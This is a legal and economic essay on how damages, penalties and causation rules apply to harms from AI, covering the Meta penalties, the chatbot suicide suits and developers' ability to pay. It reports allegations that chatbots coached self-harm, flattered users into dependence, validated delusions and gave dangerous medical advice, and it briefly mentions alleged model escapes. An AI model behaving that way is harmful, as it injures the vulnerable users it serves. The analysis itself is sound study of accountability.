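In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Before a class can seek damages in federal court, a judge must find that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them. The shopping assistant's users would probably meet this test if a single ranking rule made them all overpay. They might fail it if the assistant gave each user a different false reason to buy, because the court might have to examine millions of conversations.

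AI can therefore make class actions easier, by replacing thousands of human decisions with one program, or harder, by treating every customer differently. Lawmakers have some control over which happens. If a law banned the sale of a deceptive assistant regardless of what it told any particular user, all 200 million claims would depend on the same question.

Many companies avoid class actions by requiring customers to take disputes to individual arbitration. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld such clauses in 2011. In 2013 it enforced one even though proving the claim would have cost far more than any one plaintiff could win. The clauses don't bind strangers harmed by a product, or a state that sues in its own name.

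Even a successful class action may cost the developer little. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2019 that about 4% of the people notified of consumer settlements had filed a claim. If 4% of the assistant's users claimed their $5, and the settlement let the developer keep the unclaimed money, the developer would pay $40 million plus legal fees for $1 billion of harm.

The lawyers may also settle for too little. A lawyer who can earn $75 million by settling for $300 million today may prefer that to years of work on a claim worth $1 billion, and a client with $5 at stake has little reason to object. Google once agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle privacy claims on behalf of about 129 million people, or about 7 cents per person. The money was to go to lawyers and nonprofits, and none to the users. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2019 because of doubts about the plaintiffs' standing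 to sue.

### Harm that only statistics can show

Sometimes a court can measure the harm to a group without knowing which members suffered it. Suppose a lender's AI system rejects 1,000 applicants from a minority group, and a fair system would have rejected 800. The other 200 each lost $10,000, so the harm is $2 million, but nobody can tell who they are. Each rejected applicant has only a 20% chance of being one of them, so each would lose an individual suit that required proof of personal loss.

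If all 1,000 applicants could sue as a class and the court used the ratio method from the loss-of-chance cases, the lender would pay $2 million, or $2,000 to each applicant. The total under that method is right only if nearly everyone affected sues, a practical problem that the class action removes.

The Supreme Court has been wary of this kind of statistical proof. In 2011 it rejected a plan to decide the discrimination claims of about 1.5 million Walmart employees by trying a sample and extrapolating. In 2016 it let slaughterhouse workers rely on the average time spent putting on protective gear, because each worker could have used the same averages in an individual lawsuit. The rejected borrowers could not use statistics this way, because a 20% chance is not enough to prove a claim under the ordinary rule. They would need a law that adopted proportional liability or one that penalized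 the use of the biased system itself.

Copyright claims over AI training raise a similar difficulty. Removing any one book from a model's training data might change nothing, even though removing all the books might ruin the model. Statutory damages avoid this problem because an author doesn't have to show how much one book contributed.

### A fixed price per violation

US copyright law lets the owner of a work registered in time claim between $750 and $150,000 for a willful infringement, without proving any loss. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He later let the owners sue as a class. Excluding duplicates and books without a timely registration left about 482,000 works, so Anthropic faced possible damages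 of between $362 million and $72 billion.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,100 per book before legal fees. Whether that is too much depends on what the authors lost. If they lost one $20 sale per book, the harm was just under $10 million and the settlement was about 155 times as large. If they lost a license fee, the settlement was too small. In 2024, HarperCollins arranged to license some titles for AI training at $5,000 each, which would come to $2.4 billion for the same books. The $10 million figure is closer to the harm the court recognized, since Judge Alsup had ruled that Anthropic didn't need permission to train on the books.

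The total also depends on what counts as one violation, as in California's suit against OpenAI. An Illinois law sets damages of $1,000 or $5,000 for collecting fingerprints or face scans without consent. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that the restaurant chain White Castle broke the law every time an employee scanned a finger. White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The legislature changed the law the next year to allow only one recovery per person.

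### New Mexico's $25 billion penalty

New Mexico's consumer law allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. Two juries applied it to Meta in 2026 and counted violations very differently.

The first case was about the dangers of Instagram and Facebook to children. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. They found 75,000 violations, which came to $375 million.

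The second case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm harvested data from millions of Facebook users. Jurors found that 26 statements by Meta and its leaders about privacy and other policies were misleading. They multiplied that number by the statements' potential audience in the state to get almost 43.9 million violations, according to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. That implies an average audience of about 1.7 million per statement, in a state with 1.4 million active Facebook users.

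At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been $219.5 billion, more than Meta's 2025 revenue. Judge Francis Mathew cut it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Meta had proposed at most $3.45 billion, and the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion.

None of these figures came from an estimate of what people lost. *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico* (Vanian, 2026) quotes Mathew's reasons: the number of violations, how long they went on, the role of senior executives and the size of the audience. The penalty is about $18,000 per Facebook user in the state. In 2022 Meta had settled a nationwide class action over the same scandal for $725 million, about $3 per user. Even if that settlement covered only 1% of the real harm, the New Mexico penalty would be about 60 times the harm per user.

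Penalties can reasonably exceed the harm, since they are also meant to punish and many violators are never caught. But this penalty is so far above any plausible loss that a developer can learn little from it about how much a precaution is worth. If the jury had counted the 1.1 million New Mexicans whose data was exposed to apps tied to misuse, the maximum penalty would have been $5.5 billion.

Peter Ormerod, a law professor whom Knauth and Novak Jones interviewed, said the method of counting is also the weakest point on appeal, because the state didn't have to prove that any particular person saw or relied on a statement. Another professor, Eric Goldman, asked how many times one company can dupe the same person. A third, Daryl Lim, noted that the penalty's size alone doesn't make it invalid, since the legislature chose to punish each willful violation. Meta also argues that the penalty breaches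 constitutional limits on excessive fines.

Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, points out that an AI product could transform the world long before a court rules on its safeguards. The Meta scandal is already almost a decade old, and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years, during which interest would add $3.75 billion a year. Olson also reports that AI developers may be easier to sue than Meta was. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from suits over what their users post, but legal experts say it doesn't cover what a model writes.

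### Paying to end a public nuisance

After the jury's verdict in the child-safety case, the judge decided separately that Meta had helped create a public nuisance. Public nuisance law distinguishes public rights from private ones, a distinction that comes from older disputes over land and water. A factory that pollutes a stream creates a public nuisance if it kills fish that everyone has a right to catch, but not merely because it deprives 50 landowners of water. The judge held that the harm to children's mental health had also affected the public by spreading to schools, hospitals and the police.

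The state's evidence would have been much weaker in a suit by one child. An expert estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health problem would not have had it without social media. The highest estimate for any single problem was 40%, for disordered eating in middle school. A child relying only on these statistics would lose under the more-likely-than-not rule. The state only had to show that Meta contributed substantially to the crisis as a whole.

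The judge then ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. The state had asked for $953 million (Koch 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). The judge shortened the state's 15-year plan to five years and reduced the sum to reflect Meta's share of the market, because other social media companies had contributed to the harm. Unlike the $25 billion penalty, this figure is clearly connected to the harm, but it covers only the future cost of dealing with it, so a teenager who was depressed for three years and has recovered gets nothing.

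A nuisance order can also prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, but New Mexico courts require the harm to be "highly probable". If California's courts applied the same standard in the state's nuisance suit against OpenAI, a 1% chance of a disastrous escape would not justify an order, but the risk of further minor escapes might, given how many incidents California already alleges.

Critics say these suits turn judges into regulators. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 partly for this reason. The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to stop minors from having romantic or sexual conversations with its AI chatbots. But the judge took the critics' concern seriously and left features such as infinite scroll to legislators, because restricting one company could send its users to competitors.

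### The $17 billion settlement

Twenty days after that judgment, Meta agreed to settle similar claims by 47 states. Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). CalMatters reports that Meta would pay just over $12 billion, rising to $17 billion only if other social media companies settle related claims.

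The states announced what the money was for but not how they arrived at the amount. New Mexico's fund, at about $270 per resident, allows a rough comparison. At that rate, the 47 states, with around 285 million people, would need about $77 billion, and the settlement would cover at most 22% of that. The comparison probably overstates the shortfall, because New Mexico has unusually high rates of teenage depression and too few clinics.

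The payment is probably too small to affect Meta's decisions. Spread over ten years, each year's share is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Florida's attorney general, whose state didn't join the settlement, called it a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*).

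The required design changes may matter more than the money. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day, which would fall to one hour if other platforms accepted similar terms. That condition partly solves the problem that worried the New Mexico judge. But attorneys general and a company negotiated these rules for most of the country's teenagers without a vote by any legislature.

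### When people lose only money

The shopping assistant's users could rely on consumer law because the developer deceived them. If it had only been careless, they would have faced the economic-loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims by people who lost money but suffered no injury to their body or property. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of households from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. California's supreme court refused those businesses damages in 2019 because it saw no workable way to compensate them without also allowing claims from their suppliers, their employees and others further removed from the leak.

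The rule would exclude much of the harm from an AI outage. Suppose a careless update to an AI payment system stops 100,000 shops from trading for a day, costing each one $1,000. An ice cream shop could recover for stock that melted because the same system switched off its freezers, but a bakery that lost only sales could not recover for them. Shops with a contract could sue under it, but software contracts often cap damages at a small amount. When a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million.

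The economic argument for the rule is that the shops' lost business overstates the loss to society. Some of the bakery's customers bought bread elsewhere or came back the next day. If $80 million of the shops' $100 million in lost business went to other shops or other days, society lost only about $20 million, and damages of $100 million would make the developer too cautious. But under the rule, the developer pays nothing, even for the $20 million that society did lose.

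Workers who lose their jobs to AI have an even weaker claim. A translator whose clients switch to an AI model suffers a serious loss, but competing for customers is not a legal wrong, and the clients gain from lower prices. The translator's claim would fail even without the economic-loss rule.

### Harm to something everyone shares

Each user of the shopping assistant lost $5, so a court could in principle add up the losses. Some harm from AI can't be added up. If convincing fake videos become common, juries may stop believing real ones, and voters may dismiss a genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe. Everyone is worse off, but a class action doesn't help because hardly anyone could show a measurable loss of their own to combine with others'.

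Governments can still impose penalties, but they usually don't base the amount on the harm done. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, a political consultant sent thousands of voters a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, which would have been just as illegal with a human voice. In an earlier case, a judge based Meta's penalty for breaking Washington's campaign finance law on the number of violations, not on damage to any election. The judge ordered Meta to pay $24.66 million, which the Washington State Attorney General's Office explains was the maximum of $30,000 for each of 822 intentional violations.

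Governments can claim damages on the public's behalf when an oil spill harms nature, and they have tried to price this shared good directly. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, economists working for Alaska asked about 1,000 American households what they would pay to prevent another one like it. The median answer was $31, which came to $2.8 billion across 91 million households. Exxon had settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million.

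Economists could, in principle, ask households what they would pay to keep faked recordings out of elections, but answers to such surveys sometimes barely change with the size of the harm. In a study that Exxon funded, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. A small decline in public trust is harder to picture than a dead bird. There is also no comparable law that lets governments collect damages for such a decline from AI developers.

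## What have lawsuits over AI shown so far about causation and damages?

No particular person can sue over a loss of public trust, but since 2024 families have sued chatbot developers over suicides, killings and bad medical advice. These should be among the easier AI cases for tort law because they involve a named victim, a known developer and usually a record of the conversation. Even so, few of them have reached judgment, and courts have mostly decided only whether a case can go ahead.

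### The first chatbot case

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, soon after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging that the app had harmed his mental health and lacked basic protections for children.

The company argued that its app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment protected what its characters wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates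 Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally caused emotional distress, because the conduct Garcia alleged was not outrageous enough.

Conway was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so she assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true and made no finding about why Sewell died. For example, she thought Google might have known the product was defective, given its decision in 2021 not to launch the model. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that she could not yet consider any evidence of what Google did afterwards to correct the problem.

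The parties settled in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. No jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death or what his family had lost.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT coached him, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch the model he used, GPT-4o, ahead of a Google announcement. They also say OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

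OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its main arguments, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports, are that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Both sides rely on the same chat history, and a jury could find that ChatGPT both urged him to get help and made his death more likely.

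In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate the Raines' suit with 11 others. The plaintiffs' petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users dependent on it by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy and flattering them. Four of the seven suits whose plaintiffs asked for coordination concern deaths. The other three come from users who say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically. Psychological harm is harder to sue over in negligence because the duty of care is narrower for emotional harm.

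By December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a service, the families would lose their strict product liability claims and have to rely mainly on negligence.

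Other suits allege a more direct path from the chatbot's advice to the injury. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Bowen Wan's parents say ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily epilepsy medicine from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. If the evidence showed that she had already decided to stop, OpenAI could argue that she would have done so without ChatGPT.

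Causation is harder to prove when the user hurts someone else. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, and Soelberg's alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

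### Would more testing have made a difference?

In a negligence case, the defendant's carelessness must have caused the death, and it is not enough that the chatbot did. Lawyers call this tortious-aspect causation. Even if OpenAI cut its testing short, the Raines would have to show that more testing would have led to a change that kept Adam alive.

Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot's replies led to a teenager's suicide and that its developer carelessly skipped a test. There is a 70% chance that the test would have revealed the danger. If the test had revealed it, there is an 80% chance that the developer would have warned parents. If the developer had warned them, there is an 80% chance that this teenager's parents would have taken the app away in time. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is about 45% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the court requires the whole chain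 to be more likely than not, the family recovers no damages.

Weil thinks this requirement will often defeat negligence claims because AI models are opaque. If nobody can trace why a model gave a harmful answer, it is hard to show that a particular test would have caught the problem. He therefore favors strict liability, under which the family would not have to show this. They would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, which OpenAI disputes in Adam's case.

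The opacity of an AI model matters less when the carelessness was leaving out a specific safeguard. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm. If that is right, a rule that ended such conversations would have applied to him, and a jury can see that without knowing how the model works. OpenAI could still argue that he would have turned to another chatbot or a website, but that is a question about a teenager's behavior, which juries are used to judging.

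If a developer skips a test, the family's lawyers have a harder case to build because there is no result to find. If it runs the test, sees a bad result and releases the model anyway, they have much better evidence, and the developer may also owe punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can therefore discourage companies from investigating their own products. It may also discourage them from speaking openly about danger. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to push executives to tone down their public warnings about AI, since plaintiffs can use those warnings to show that the harm was foreseeable.

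### How courts have made causation easier to prove

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation when the ordinary rules would shut out a whole category of plausible claims. In cases about missing warnings, for instance, many courts apply a "heeding presumption", which assumes that the victim would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. If a court assumed this about the parents in the example, the chance that the missing test made the difference would rise from 45% to 56%, and they could win.

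Under the presumption, families do not have to prove what they would have done. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, says that his son would not have used ChatGPT if he had known of the risk. A defendant can easily dismiss such a statement as hindsight.

California courts, however, have not generally adopted the heeding presumption, and most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a man had killed himself soon after starting an antidepressant, and his widow argued that its maker should have warned of the risk. A federal appeals court applying California law ruled against her because she had not shown that a stronger warning would have changed how his doctor treated him. A chatbot's developer can warn users and parents directly, so the families suing OpenAI may find it easier to prove that a warning would have made a difference.

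*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is more useful for cases about skipped tests, because the court had to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of a careless overdose. A Navy hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a hormone drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her experts linked the disease to the drug but could less easily show that the correct dose would have been safe. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that giving too much of a drug is careless because it makes harmful side effects more likely. When such a side effect followed, the court could infer that the overdose had caused it.

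The same reasoning could help the family of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself. If it is careless to skip testing how the chatbot responds to suicidal users because skipping those tests makes such encouragement more likely, a jury could infer that the tests would have prevented his death. The jury could not draw that inference if the developer had skipped only its tests for help with biological weapons, since those aren't meant to prevent suicides. The *Zuchowicz* court applied Connecticut law, so California's courts don't have to follow its decision.

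Some courts have gone further. In a 1962 case that Ramakrishnan cites, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but the court ordered full damages. Ramakrishnan explains that juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict. A judge who sees strong evidence of carelessness can therefore let the jury decide a case even when the evidence of causation is fairly weak.

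These cases give good reason to doubt the claim that opacity will defeat negligence suits. They are much less useful for predicting what a developer will owe, because the result depends on how lenient the judge is and how badly the company behaved. Leniency can also turn underpayment into overpayment, since a developer that owed nothing for deaths like the one in the example could owe full damages for all of them.

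All of these doctrines also assume a known victim and a known defendant. They would do little to help a hospital that cannot tell whose model an attacker used, or heart patients who don't know that an AI system made their air dirtier.

### Inferring fault from what the model did

A family may also struggle to prove that the developer was careless, since the company holds most of the evidence. Product liability law makes similar problems of proof easier. If a new car's brakes suddenly fail, a jury may infer that they were defective even if nobody can identify the faulty part.

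Ramakrishnan proposes a similar malfunction rule for negligence claims about AI. It would apply when a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. For example, it would clearly cover an agent that stole money from a stranger's account. The plaintiff could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, but the developer could still try to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care.

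The rule is about fault, but it could also help with causation. If a jury inferred carelessness from the harmful reply itself, the family would not have to identify a skipped test and prove what it would have revealed. They would still have to prove that the reply led to the death.

This would be an advantage over an ordinary claim of defective design, for which plaintiffs often have to describe a safer design the company could have used. The National Law Review article suggests that describing one may be difficult with AI, because no particular piece of programming produces a particular reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

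A chatbot malfunction is harder to identify than a brake failure. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, a jury would have to decide whether a few harmful replies among many appropriate ones count as a malfunction. In Bowen Wan's case, the alleged failure was a plan for coming off her medicine. Doctors write such plans too, so the jury would need medical evidence that this one was dangerous, and the shortcut would do little to reduce what the family has to prove.

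### What a death has cost so far

The Garcia settlement must have cost Character Technologies or Google something, but the sum is undisclosed, so other developers cannot use it to work out what a precaution is worth. The strongest claims may also settle before a jury hears them, which would make verdicts a poor guide to the cases that settled.

A verdict against Tesla does provide figures. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes automatically, when he bent down to look for his phone. His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, including $59 million for her death. It put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, so Tesla owed about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla challenged the verdict.

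The jury found that Tesla was a cause of the crash and then assigned it 33% of the responsibility, so the 33% is not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. Tesla's share of the award for the death was about $19.5 million, more than the $14.2 million that the U.S. Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. A jury can therefore value a life well above the government's figure, although one verdict is weak evidence of what juries award on average.

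Juries in the chatbot cases may divide the blame in the same way. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI attributes Adam's death at least partly to his own misuse of ChatGPT. If a California jury valued a death at $10 million and put 60% of the blame on the user, the developer would pay the family $4 million, even if reasonable care by the developer would have prevented the death.

State governments are seeking much larger sums. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Florida wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*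 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not.

A state can often win a deception case without proving that the false statement injured anyone. The penalty may then depend on how the court counts violations, as it did for Meta in New Mexico. OpenAI could therefore owe a state a very large penalty before any jury decides whether ChatGPT caused a particular death.

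## Does the threat of damages deter a company that could not pay them?

A developer as large as OpenAI could pay damages for every death in the suits against it. But the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns, and once a company is bankrupt, it pays nothing for further harm.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company has too little reason to take care when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats the risk of owing $100,000 exactly like the risk of owing $30,000. In general, a company with assets A that runs a risk p of causing harm H expects to pay p × min(A, H), where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two, while the expected harm is p × H. When H is larger than A, the company may also do something dangerous that isn't worth doing at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets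 that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

### What frontier developers could pay

The leading developers have a lot to lose. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

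| Harm | Share that Anthropic's cash would cover | Share that OpenAI's valuation would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 66% | All |
| $1 trillion | 13% | All |
| $5 trillion | 3% | 25% |
| $14.2 trillion | 1% | 9% |

The last row shows the value of a million deaths at the U.S. government's figure of $14.2 million per life. Courts often award less, but even at $2 million per death, roughly the September 11 fund's average, the total would be $2 trillion.

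Victims could not collect most of OpenAI's valuation, because it consists largely of profits that investors expect later. They might not get all of Anthropic's cash either, because the company has promised to spend huge sums, mostly on computing power. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts these commitments at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. In a bankruptcy, suppliers could claim damages for broken contracts, and they would generally share the money with victims in proportion to what each was owed. If suppliers claimed $441 billion and victims $1 trillion, the victims would get about $91 billion of the $131 billion, or 9% of their loss. Suppliers would probably claim less than $441 billion, since they could sell the computing power to someone else.

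How much the threat of damages deters a company depends on what its owners stand to lose, not on what victims can collect. OpenAI's owners could lose shares worth $1.25 trillion, so the amount that matters for deterrence is closer to the company's valuation than to its cash. But a catastrophe might destroy that value even if nobody sued, for example because the government shut the company down. In that case the owners already have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, and the threat of damages adds little.

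Smaller developers have much less to lose. A large developer could also run its riskiest work through a subsidiary with few assets, since courts rarely make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts.

### How much safety would the developer buy?

Ramakrishnan gives the example, mentioned earlier, of a developer with $5 billion in assets that risks causing $200 billion of harm. The risk is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows its costs under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

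| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer expects to pay | Developer's total | Expected harm | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 200 | 400 |

The developer picks the basic regime because it has the lowest total in the fifth column. Society's total is lowest with the comprehensive regime. The developer's choice saves it $145 million and costs society an extra $1.6 billion.

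The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that favors strict liability for catastrophic harm, calls it a "powerful incentive" to make models safe before release. It has some effect in this example. A developer that took no precautions would expect to pay $100 million, so it spends $10 million to halve the risk, but it has no reason to reduce the risk further.

A developer with more than $8 billion to lose would choose the advanced regime, and one with more than $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive one. Anthropic and OpenAI are well above both figures, so the example fits a start-up better. A government could in principle bar companies with less than $37.5 billion from building such models. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such a rule, like compulsory insurance, can keep out companies whose work is worth the risk.

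But $200 million is only about a day's revenue for Anthropic at the third-quarter rate Williams reports, and some precautions cost far more. Delaying a new model for several months could cost billions. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $2 billion in lost sales and reduce the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1%. The delay is worth it for society because it prevents $4 billion of expected harm. But a developer with $131 billion to lose would reduce its own expected payment by only $524 million, so it would release the model immediately.

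### Does negligence work better?

A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability better precautions only make it less likely that the company will have to pay. Shavell showed that a company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause may therefore take proper care under negligence, even if it would take less under strict liability.

Negligence's advantage over strict liability is clearest for precautions that make a disaster smaller rather than less likely. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. A disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage after the more profitable release and $1 trillion after the other. If the developer has only $500 billion in assets to pay damages, its expected cost under strict liability is $5 billion either way, so it chooses the more profitable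 release. Under negligence, it could avoid that $5 billion by choosing the safer release, if a court would regard that as reasonable care.

Negligence gives the $5 billion developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, though Ramakrishnan says it does so for both. If a court treats the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than a total of $60 million with the basic regime. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, so the developer would rather pay for the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. It will not spend more than $60 million on safety under either rule, because being careless costs it no more than that.

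Hand's test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. It would require the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. A court that correctly required the comprehensive regime would therefore get less safety from this developer than a court that set the standard too low.

If negligence law required the comprehensive regime, a developer with more than $30 billion would comply. Under strict liability, a developer would choose that regime if it had more than $37.5 billion, so negligence does better only for developers between those two figures. Negligence can do worse if courts require only the advanced regime. A developer with $131 billion would then adopt the advanced regime, whereas under strict liability it would choose the comprehensive one.

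Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014) explain in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* that the advantage of negligence also depends on how strictly courts require proof that the carelessness itself caused the harm. Suppose the court requires the advanced regime, which costs $50 million, and the $5 billion developer uses the basic one. The risk of a catastrophe is then 1% instead of 0.5%, so if one happens, there is a 50% chance that the carelessness caused it.

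| What the court does after a catastrophe | Developer's total with the basic regime | Regime it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Always awards full damages | $60 million | Advanced |
| Finds out whether carelessness was the cause, and awards full damages only if it was | $35 million | Basic |
| Requires proof that carelessness was more likely than not the cause, but has only these statistics | $10 million | Basic |
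| Always awards half of full damages | $60 million | Advanced |

In the second row, the developer saves $15 million by choosing the basic regime over the advanced one, as it does under strict liability. In the third, it pays no damages, because a 50% chance falls just short of the usual standard of proof.

Proportional liability, in the last row, works as well as full damages here because half of $200 billion is still 20 times what the developer owns. Stremitzer and Tabbach conclude that it is the best of the negligence rules when companies may be unable to pay and courts may misjudge what care is reasonable. They also cite evidence that courts often award full damages if carelessness increased the risk, including *Zuchowicz*, the drug overdose case. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger where courts do this.

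Economists have also challenged the advantage of negligence on other grounds. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence if precautions cost money rather than effort. One reason is that the owners of a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway, so spending it on safety costs them slightly less than it seems. This effect is small in the example, changing each total by less than $1 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, reject the general view that insolvency is less of a problem under negligence.

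### Whether to build or release at all

A careful company can still do something too dangerous to be worthwhile. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains why the liability rule matters for such decisions. A driver who must pay for every accident considers both how much to drive (which economists call the activity level) and how carefully (the level of care). If drivers pay only for careless accidents, liability gives a careful driver no reason to drive less.

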